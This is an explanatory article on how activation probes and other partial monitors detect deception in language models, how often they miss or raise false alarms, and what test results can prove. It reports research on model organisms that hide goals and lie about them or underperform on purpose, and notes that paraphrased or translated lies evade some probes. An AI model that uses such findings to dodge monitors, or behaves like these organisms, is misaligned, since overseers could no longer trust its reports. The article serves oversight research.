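# What probes and partial monitors can show about the safety of an AI system

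## What are probes and partial monitors, and what counts as a safety claim?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by passing numbers through a long series of layers. Its developers can read all of these numbers, but they have no general explanation of how the numbers produce a given answer. To monitor a model in use, they rely on narrower tools. One is the probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to detect a single property, such as whether a conversation concerns something dangerous. Other tools check the text a model writes while it works on a task, or the commands it issues. These tools are all partial monitors, meaning that each covers only some of a system's signals and only some kinds of trouble.

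Such tools depend on what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, calls monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, defines it as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it functions as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a narrower definition from Guan and colleagues, in which monitorability is how accurately a monitor predicts one specified property of an agent's actions. The experimenter chooses the property. AISI's definition covers the whole system, whereas an experiment can show good results on one property and leave many others untested. AISI also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

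### How a probe works

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it then computes a list of typically several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so even a short message yields millions of activations, and none of them is labeled to show what it represents.

A linear probe supplies a label for one property. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe the standard method, which is to train a logistic regression classifier on the activations of one layer, using a labelled dataset. The developer first collects examples and marks each one 1 if it has the property and 0 if it lacks it. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025)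 wanted to find "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write high-stakes and low-stakes user messages and rate how much was at stake in each. They then ran the messages through Llama-3.3-70B and recorded its activations at layer 31, which they chose after trying several layers.

What remains is a fit. Write h for the recorded activations. The probe has one weight for each entry of h, collected in a list w, and a constant b. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives the form for a probe that looks for deception:

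P(deception | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression picks the w and b that make the known labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights, because h often has more entries than there are examples. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a case lies.

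In a toy case with two activations, let h = (0.8, −0.3), w = (2, 1) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.57. Since σ always increases with its input, the developer can skip it and compare w·h + b directly with a threshold t. The toy case sets off an alarm if t = 0 but not if t = 1.

Fitting the probe sets w and b but not the threshold t. Someone has to choose t, the unit the probe scores (such as a message or a whole session), and the action that follows an alarm. These choices and the score make up the alarm policy, so two companies with identical probes can have very different policies.

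Judging a whole session also means turning many tokens into one score, and there is no settled method for this. McKenzie and colleagues compared six, including the average over all tokens, the highest-scoring token and the last token alone. The methods that took every token into account did best, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. Tillman and Mossing, working with a version of ChatGPT-4o, found that a form of averaging did substantially worse than using the last token. Their best-performing setups append a question about the passage, so the last token may contain something like an answer. That would explain the difference, though they do not test it.

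Probes are appealing mostly because they take little compute. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only one small multiplication. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes used roughly a millionth of the compute of medium-sized language models that classified the same conversations about equally well. However, a developer needs labelled examples to train a probe, whereas a language model can be prompted to look for something like harassment without any.

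### Other partial monitors

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where an overseer can look: activations, the chain of thought, external actions, and the messages that AI systems send each other. The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes as it works towards an answer. Korbak and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), recommend reading it for signs of an intent to misbehave, but acknowledge that this method misses some misbehaviour. Action monitors check what an agent does. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that developers now commonly use a second language model as the monitor, which reviews the actions, the chain of thought, or both. OpenAI's *Monitoring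 Monitorability* found that a weak monitor did better when it could also read the reasoning.

Other tools put activations into words. Tillman and Mossing mention one by Pan and colleagues from 2024, which decodes activations into natural language so that a person can ask open-ended questions about them. The person doesn't have to choose one property in advance, but the tool still needs testing, because a fluent description of an internal state can be wrong and look just like a correct one.

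A complete model of the internals would describe the network's computation in enough detail to predict its behaviour on every relevant input. Nobody has one for a large language model. A probe provides far less. It reduces thousands of numbers to one, and doesn't show how the model arrived at those numbers or what the later layers do with them. When w·h + b is high, a developer knows that this case resembles the labelled positives in one respect.

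The limits of these tools have become a practical concern in late 2026 because developers now depend on them for live systems. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable signal, which makes monitoring more dependent on other signals, including probes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Taylor and colleagues say many of the properties that monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

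### Recall, false alarms and rare events

Four numbers describe how well a monitor separates bad cases from harmless ones. Recall is the share of bad cases on which it raises an alarm; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms raised on bad cases. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

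Papers tend to report AUROC first, partly because it needs no threshold. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many bad runs a probe catches at a given false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents, replayed the work of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on the second model's activations to detect falsified results. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the bad runs with the threshold set for a 2% false-alarm rate, and 18.9% at 1%. McKenzie and colleagues report the same pattern, with a mean AUROC above 0.91 but recall of 43% for their best probe at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor they tried.

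These results are consistent because AUROC is an average over all pairs of a bad case and a harmless one, while a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless cases, which have almost no effect on that average. A bad case that outscores 98 of every 100 harmless ones contributes to a high AUROC, but it falls below a threshold that only one harmless case in 100 exceeds.

Error rates also depend on the unit over which they are counted. *AgentDecept* counts recall per run and false alarms per turn, where a turn is one step of a run. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a harmless run of 50 turns with a 1% false alarm rate per turn would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of at least one false alarm.

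Precision depends on how common bad cases are, which is not a property of the monitor. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are bad, and a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of about 10,100 alarms, 95 are real, which is a precision of 0.94%. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and a share π of bad cases,

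precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500, roughly a hundred times lower than 1%. Changing π alone has an equally large effect on precision. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the cases were high-stakes. On such a set, 43% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate means that about 98% of alarms are real. Among a million sessions with 100 bad ones, only about 0.4% of the same probe's alarms would be real at the same threshold.

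Whether that is a problem depends on what the alarm triggers. If an alarm cuts off the user, the monitor in the table cuts off 9,999 people who did nothing wrong. If it sends the session to a slower and better reviewer, that reviewer has to read 1% of the traffic, which includes 95 of the 100 bad sessions. This is why McKenzie and colleagues recommend their probes as a first filter and advise against using them alone where false alarms directly affect users.

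### Three statements that are easy to run together

A safety claim is a statement that a given system, in a given use, will not cause a given harm more often than a stated rate. For example, a claim might be that a certain coding agent, working in one company's repositories, will delete production data without permission in no more than one session in a million. "The model is safe" doesn't specify a use, harm or rate, so an auditor cannot check it. The claim needs a rate because testing cannot show that a harm will never happen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model into every environment it might meet.

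Results about monitors come in weaker forms, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The claim that *the probe separates the test examples* is about a fixed set of labelled cases, and an AUROC is good evidence for it. Its usefulness depends on which cases are in the set. McKenzie and colleagues discarded test conversations that GPT-4o rated as middling in their stakes or labelled with low confidence. This made the labels cleaner, but real users also have ambiguous conversations, so the AUROC of 0.91 describes the clearer cases.

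*The monitor catches the behaviour in use.* This is a prediction about cases that nobody has labelled yet. It needs a threshold, a recall at that threshold, and test cases that resemble the live ones. The same experiments show a gap between synthetic messages and the setting of use, since as few as 32 labelled samples from that setting significantly improved probes trained on synthetic messages alone. The claim also needs coverage, meaning that the monitor is in a position to see the activity. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, separates coverage from the claims that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. This separation is sensible because even a monitor with excellent recall catches nothing from a team whose agents run outside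 it.

The claim that *the system is safe* is about harm, and recall alone does not determine how much harm occurs. At 95% recall, a monitor misses 5 bad sessions in a million if 100 are bad, and 500 if 10,000 are bad. Someone must also act on an alarm in time, which monika_j and Hobbhahn explicitly set aside when they leave sandboxes and blocking out of their proposal. Some harms may also have no probe trained to detect them. McKenzie and colleagues name this as a practical difficulty of their own method, because developers have to decide in advance which concepts to monitor and may overlook one that matters. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that, in its observations of models at work inside the company, monitors may miss misbehaviour and the findings may not hold in other settings.

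A probe's low recall also doesn't show that a safety claim is false. A coding agent with no access to production data satisfies the claim that it won't delete that data, even if the probe monitoring the agent has low recall.

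## What does a probe detect?

A high AUROC for a deception probe shows that the model's activations differ between conversations labelled "deceptive" and those labelled "honest". They may differ in several ways at once. The probe may respond to deception itself, meaning an attempt by the model to mislead someone. It may also respond to a correlate that often comes with deception, such as a dramatic tone or a role-play setting, or to words in the prompt, such as the instruction to lie that the researchers used to produce the deceptive examples.

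The training data can't always separate these, as a toy case shows. Suppose three activations record the intent to mislead, the role-play setting and the instruction to lie, each as 1 or 0. In every deceptive training example all three are 1, and in every honest one all three are 0. Only the sum of the three weights then affects the training scores, so logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights splits the total evenly. Say each weight is 1 and b = −1.5. Deceptive examples score 1.5, honest ones score −1.5, and the AUROC is 1. But at a threshold of 0, the probe misses a lie told without an instruction or a role-play, which scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and flags an honest answer given with both, which scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Held-out examples from the same dataset wouldn't expose the fault, because the three features coincide there too.

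### Re-testing a deception probe

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B, which several later papers re-test. One training set paired instructions to be honest or deceptive with simple factual statements, cut off before the end so that each could still turn out true or false. Another used role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. The test settings included role-plays and a simulated trading firm, where the model can trade on a tip against company policy and then has to answer its boss's questions about the trade.

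Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but judged the probes insufficient as a robust defence and warned that the choice of threshold was unstable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the result only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens pooled across texts, whereas the method as described used one average score per text. Correcting this lowered recall on the role-plays from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC would not have changed, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

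The 1% is also a rate on everyday requests, which rarely resemble deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two of the released probes on harder honest cases, where the model said false things without trying to fool anyone, such as when it was sarcastic, played "wrong answers only" or recited a line as an actor in rehearsal. Both probes raised alarms on 87% to 100% of these texts. When the model paraphrased a deceptive line or translated it into Spanish, the rate stayed below 36%. The two probes could also disagree. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-plays raised an alarm on 96% of the texts and the other probe on 4%.

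Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play framing, false statements or deception as a topic, without distinguishing among them. They don't extend this conclusion to other probes. The translations suggest that the topic alone is a poor explanation, because translated lies are still about deception but set off far fewer alarms. How bad the results look also depends on what the probe is supposed to detect. When a model plays "wrong answers only", it has every reason to think its answers are false, so an alarm is an error for a deception probe but a correct detection for a falsehood probe.

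*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) provides evidence on the third possibility, words in the prompt. Its test set mixes deceptive answers that a model wrote after an added instruction to deceive with a smaller number of spontaneous ones, written without that instruction. The lie detector for Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the whole set. A paired version of the measure, computed separately for each group across two models and two versions of the detector, ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 on the instructed lies but only from 0.53 to 0.72 on the spontaneous ones. The spontaneous lies had little effect on the overall figure because they made up only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers for the 70B model, or 4%.

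A detector that relies on traces of the instruction would produce this pattern. A detector that works properly on deliberate lies would also produce it if many of the spontaneous examples were honest mistakes labelled as deceptive. The split doesn't show which explanation is correct, but under either one the 0.98 is only weak evidence of how well the detector catches lies that nobody asked for.

There is also evidence that probes detect more than surface features. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports only a weak and inconsistent relation between probe scores and entropy, a measure of how unsure the model is about its next token. The idea that the two might be related resembles a theory that lying takes people extra mental effort. Correcting for entropy left the probe's signal almost intact. Probes trained on texts in varied styles also learned features that carried over beyond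 style, but it is still unclear what those features represent.

Deception may correspond to several distinct patterns in a model's activations, in which case a probe could track one accurately and still miss the others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes for 16 types of deception in Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. The probes' scores fell into five clusters, and within a cluster that included white lies, the correlations between probes ranged from 0.84 to 0.97.

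### Why strategic deception is hard to label

To check whether a probe tracks strategic deception, a researcher needs cases where a model was certainly deceiving and cases where it certainly wasn't. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such cases. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. The correct label therefore depends on the model's beliefs and aims, as well as on whether its words were true.

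Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. A stick insect, for example, misleads predators without intending to. Other cases are harder to classify. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may understand what its owner believes, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. An experimenter could test this by having the owner look sceptical and watching whether the dog gives up. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice raises the same problem, because its answers alone don't show whether it is trying to mislead them or has only learned to answer wrongly when it sees the name.

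Role-play is another obstacle. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about an incident at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK counts this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect the model was writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like this, a very common answer was an AI safety researcher.

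Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it then claimed to be Qwen. A researcher might label this a lie because it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere. But it may be an honest mistake caused by the prompt, since they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas a simple request to stop role-playing almost always worked after a MASK scenario.

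One way around the problem is to look for lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, rather than intent. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, November 2025) contains tests with both prompted lies and lies that models had learned in training. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary of the results, two existing families of detectors, including the Goldowsky-Dill probes, had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 0.5.

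But a detector can also score low because the labels are wrong. In one *Liars' Bench* setting, models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model gets the same question right when the wording is benign. Cooney and colleagues used a model without safety refusals to check the labels for Llama-3.3-70B, and the checking model disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. They also suspect that around a third of the questions have a wrong or ambiguous answer key, though they aren't sure how much this affects the published results.

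To address this, they trained 13 "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a hidden flaw to test detection methods. Each reasons about its secret in its chain of thought and denies it in its answer. One organism takes the user to be female. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender. This is better evidence that the model holds the belief it denies.

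On these organisms, the probes did much worse than on prompted lies. The median balanced accuracy of a probe built to the Goldowsky-Dill method fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and that of a new probe, which reads activations after the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of its drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but the researchers had given it an advantage by keeping only examples where the belief was visible in that text. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can already expose.

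### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report the best evidence so far that a probe can detect something the text doesn't contain. They target "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and make no claim about intent. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts. The training labels come mostly from conversations where the text shows whether a statement is a knowing falsehood, for instance because an assistant misreports a tool result from a few lines earlier. They then tested the probes on conversations where the text doesn't show this.

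In the clearest test, two model organisms both denied having the same hidden goal. One had the goal and was lying, and the other was telling the truth. With the chain of thought removed, their transcripts looked alike, so a monitor that saw only the text could do no better than guess. The probe separated the two sets of transcripts with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

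The two organisms have different weights, so their activations would differ even if neither of them lied, and the probe might only have detected which model produced them. This is less likely than it sounds, because nobody trained the probe to tell the two apart, and other tests hold the model fixed. In one such test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of eight organisms about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms at maths.

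One model organism provides a further control. It steers users who ask about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only if the system prompt says they are enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to enterprise customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the model gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of cases. A probe that detected the model's identity or the topic should have flagged the denials to both groups.

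Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it talks to a free user. They explain the poor result on the maths organism in a similar way, and back this up with a second tool that describes activations in words. The probe also did much better, with an AUROC of 0.93, once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. These explanations may well be right, but they are hard to refute, because if researchers can always attribute a miss to a missing belief, they are partly using the probe's own output to judge its accuracy.

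Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done poorly on them. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more training data and read several layers at once. They also scored each case by comparing a "yes" with a "no" in answer to a follow-up question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", which cancels out some of what the context contributes. It isn't clear how much each change helped. They also tried a much simpler method, which was to ask the model the follow-up question and compare the probabilities it gave to the two answers. This did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight organisms against 0.908 for the probe, so the signal, whatever it is, is also present in the model's output probabilities.

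### Four tests that narrow the meaning

A control task tests whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model represents or only what the probe has learned itself. Hewitt and Liang proposed the idea in 2019. The researcher gives every word a fixed random label, so that "river" might always be 1 and "cat" always 0. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them has memorised the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task "selectivity". If the gap is small, the real result may come from memorisation too. Larger probes can memorise more, so control tasks matter more for a probe like the small transformer that Hollinsworth and colleagues used.

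A probe can do much better on the real labels than on random ones without having found the right property. For example, a probe that responds only to an instruction to lie would show this gap.

Removal tests whether the model uses the direction w that the probe has found. The researcher subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

Since w·h′ = 0, the probe now gives every input the same score, b. The model then continues computing from h′, and the researcher checks whether its behaviour has changed. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues as a good example. Removing one direction made several open models stop refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The benchmark result is essential because a generally damaged model might also stop refusing.

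If the behaviour disappears and the model otherwise works normally, the direction plays some part in producing that behaviour. If it persists, the probe may still be a good detector. The model may store the same information elsewhere, or the direction may carry a by-product of the lie that later layers don't need.

Steering adds the direction instead, h′ = h + αw, where α sets the strength. If the model lies more at higher α, that shows a push along w can cause lying, but not that w normally causes it, since a hard enough push along a merely related direction can also change what a model does. A failure to steer is weak evidence against a detector, because a direction can be useful for predicting lies without controlling them. Gupta and colleagues point to research in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best one for controlling it. Causal tests therefore matter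 most for claims that the probe has found the mechanism of deception, and less when it is only meant as an alarm.

The last test compares the probe with a monitor that sees only text. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran it on agents instructed to pursue a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, while the best text monitors had 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger when the threshold was strict enough to limit false alarms to 1%. At that threshold, on an agent built on Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a text monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model. Probes also did well compared with text-based methods in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), although the opposing team was able to cause false alarms.

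A comparison between a probe and a text monitor is fair only if both have the same information. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes this an explicit condition and asks researchers to state anything the text monitor didn't have. In the agent experiment, the text monitors were given neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. The agent's activations depend on its whole context, including the instruction to do the side task, so some of the probe's lead may come from that instruction, which the text monitors didn't have. The design guards against a probe that detects only the instruction. Steps before the first side-task action count as harmless, even though the agent already has the instruction by then, so such a probe would raise false alarms on all of them.

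Even if a probe clearly outperforms a fair text monitor, that doesn't show what the probe detects, because the text monitor may be weak. Equal performance doesn't show it either, because the two could classify cases the same way for different reasons, and both should do well when the text reveals the lie.

### The information ceiling

There is a limit to what probes could show. A model's activations are A = f(x, θ), where f is a fixed function, x is everything in the model's context, including the tokens it has written so far, and θ is its weights. Let Y be the property the overseer cares about, such as whether the model's last statement was a lie.

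Someone who has both x and θ can compute A, so there is nothing about A left for them to learn. In the notation of information theory, where H is the uncertainty that remains about a quantity, H(A | x, θ) = 0. Learning Y as well can't reduce an uncertainty of zero. The information that A adds about Y is therefore

I(Y; A | x, θ) = H(A | x, θ) − H(A | x, θ, Y) = 0 − 0 = 0.

The same holds for alarms. Any rule g that uses the activations can be written as g(f(x, θ)), which uses only the context and the weights. The best possible rule based on the context and weights is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe. Gao calls this the information ceiling. It means that a probe cannot reveal anything about the model's intentions that could not, in principle, be worked out from the context and weights.

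The two identical denials are consistent with this, because the text monitor had x but not θ. Suppose the liar and the honest model are equally likely to have written the denial. A reader then has one bit of uncertainty about whether it is a lie, and the text does not reduce that uncertainty. The activations can remove nearly all of it, because they depend on the weights. An observer with the weights could instead run the model on other questions and find the hidden goal from its behaviour.

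*The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a related limit for monitors that read a single transcript. Some properties depend on how two runs compare. For example, whether a model flatters its users depends on what it would have told someone with the opposite opinion, which one conversation doesn't show. Expertise and better instructions don't make up for the missing run. In the paper's experiments, monitors needed both a second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two.

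The ceiling applies to an unlimited observer, and no overseer is one. The prime factors of a 600-digit number are also fixed by the number, so in this sense they add no information to it, but they are still useful to someone who could not have worked them out. A probe that takes little compute can be useful in the same way, because it gives the overseer a usable piece of the model's own calculation. Gao accepts this, and found in an audit of four settings that activations substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates in two.

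A probe can also have a practical advantage when the overseer's other tools have gaps. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models from Chinese developers on politically sensitive questions that these models often answer falsely. They considered an overseer with access only to such models, whose text monitor would share the same omissions and miss the false answers. On every model except the smallest, all their probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This overseer would have no better option than the probes, although an unlimited observer would not need them.

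Doubt about what a probe detects matters more for some uses than for others. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" for lie detectors from a "strong hope". Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and it can help even if it responds to a correlate of lying, such as general misbehaviour. This is enough for an overseer who uses a probe to choose which sessions a person should read. Under the strong hope, a detector would support statements such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has goal G". To make such a statement, the overseer has to know that the probe tracks belief, even in models whose beliefs nobody has been able to check. Cooney and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that current methods were far from meeting the strong hope. The results that Hollinsworth and colleagues published in October narrow the gap on several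 of the same model organisms, but they still rely on beliefs that researchers put into the models.

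## How much can test results prove about misses and false alarms?

Suppose an auditor tests a monitor with a fixed threshold on a set of reliably labeled bad cases, and the monitor raises an alarm on every one. Recall in the test is 100%, but recall in use may be lower, because the next bad case could be the first that the monitor misses. How much lower it could plausibly be depends on how many cases the auditor tried and where they came from.

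### From a clean test to a bound

Let m be the monitor's true miss rate, meaning its miss rate over all bad cases of the kind in the test. It catches one randomly drawn bad case with probability 1 − m. If the auditor draws n cases independently, it catches all of them with probability

P(no misses) = (1 − m)^n.

A monitor that misses one bad case in ten has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of a perfect score on 20 cases, so a perfect score on 20 doesn't rule such a monitor out. To find the miss rates that a clean test does rule out, set the probability to 5% and solve for m:

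m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a monitor catches all n test cases, the upper bound on its miss rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A monitor with a higher miss rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. For more than about 30 cases, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Upper bound on the miss rate | Bad cases needed, with no misses |
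|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

The 95% means that if auditors used this method on many monitors, the bound would be too low for at most 5% of them. It isn't the probability that this particular monitor is good. That probability also depends on how good such monitors usually are.

To support the 5% bound, the auditor needs 59 cases if the monitor misses none, 93 if it misses one, and 124 if it misses two. The auditor has to choose the number before the test, because stopping at 59 after a clean run but continuing to 93 after a miss gives the monitor two chances to pass.

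Medicine has used the 3/n rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications in their own series of operations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that count a model's harmful outputs. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. The largest of the eight test sets in that review has 2,100 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to any of them, the upper bound on its harmful response rate is 0.14%, or one in 701. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to support a bound of 1%.

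An absence of events can also be mistaken for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) tested how models react to rare tool failures. It included 90 test conditions with failure rates of 0.1% or less and at most 50 trials each, and no tool failures occurred in any of them. The formula predicts that about 88 of the 90 conditions would have no failures anyway, but on a graph the result could look like an effect that fades as failures become rarer.

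### What counts as one case

The formula applies only to independent cases, and a test set often has fewer independent cases than rows. Suppose someone writes 30 scenarios and paraphrases each one nine times, which makes 300 rows. If the monitor always treats the ten versions of a scenario alike, the test contains only 30 independent cases, and a result with no errors gives a bound of 9.5% instead of 1%.

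*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers report counts that don't fit directly into a formula for independent trials. In one OpenAI result, the trials are repeated attempts at a single task. In an Anthropic result, they are tasks at which the model had 30 attempts each, and in a Gemini report, a challenge counts as solved after at least one success in 5 to 30 attempts. A reported 0% is even weaker evidence when the developer gives neither the number of trials nor a rounding rule, since 0.4% also rounds to zero.

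False alarms add up over the steps of a task. At 5% per step, ten independent steps give a harmless task a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one false alarm. If the steps aren't independent, the rate for ten-step tasks can be anywhere from 5%, when the same few tasks set off the alarm at every step, to 50%, when no task sets it off more than once. As Gao points out, an operator therefore can't work out from a per-step rate how many tasks the monitor will interrupt, and more per-step data won't help. The operator can instead measure the per-task rate directly by recording the highest score in each task and counting each task once.

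A monitor can also benefit from having several chances to catch a bad run. One that catches 20% of bad steps would catch 89% of runs with ten bad steps if its misses were independent. But it may miss all ten for the same reason, for example because the agent is working in a programming language that the training data didn't include. If its misses usually coincide like this, recall per run would stay near 20%. An auditor has to test the monitor on whole runs to measure recall per run.

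Independent bad cases are hard to find in real traffic. If 100 sessions in a million are bad, an auditor would have to review about 590,000 random sessions to collect 59 bad ones. Testers therefore write bad cases or train models to produce them, but the bound then covers only the kinds of cases they thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the other kinds with a procedure that tests a system on independent inputs and controls the probability of meeting a kind of failure that testers haven't seen before. In one version, a failure counts as unseen if the developer's existing fixes wouldn't address it. The procedure complements a miss rate, but it needs inputs like those in real use and a reliable way to recognise a failure.

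### Certifying a threshold

The same arithmetic determines how many harmless tasks a developer needs to set a threshold. Suppose the developer scores n harmless tasks, sets the threshold at the highest score among them, and raises an alarm only above it. Let s be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless tasks exceed. The false-alarm rate across all harmless tasks is above 5% only if the threshold is below s, which requires all n tasks to have scored below s. This happens with probability 0.95^n, which falls below 5% once n reaches 59. To limit the false-alarm rate to 10% instead, the developer needs 29 harmless tasks, and to limit it to 1%, 299.

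With more harmless test cases, the developer can lower the threshold and catch more bad cases. In Gao's calculations, a developer with 100 harmless cases can set the threshold at the second-highest score for a 5% false-alarm limit, or at the fifth-highest for a 10% limit. With 372 harmless cases, the threshold for the 5% limit can be set at the twelfth-highest score.

A developer who accepts a weaker guarantee needs less data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of setting a threshold. The first keeps the false-alarm rate within its target with high probability, as above. The second keeps it within the target only on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. By the paper's formula, the second needs only 19 harmless cases for a 5% target, but the threshold from any one set may be too low to meet it. The paper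 recommends the first when a single violation would have serious consequences and there is enough data.

Neither version guarantees any particular recall. Schirmer and colleagues used the same method with two signals to detect wrong maths solutions by Mistral-7B, a small open model. With a false-alarm target of about 30%, a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to collect, caught around half. A developer can calibrate for misses instead, but then has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results.

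### Four monitors with locked thresholds

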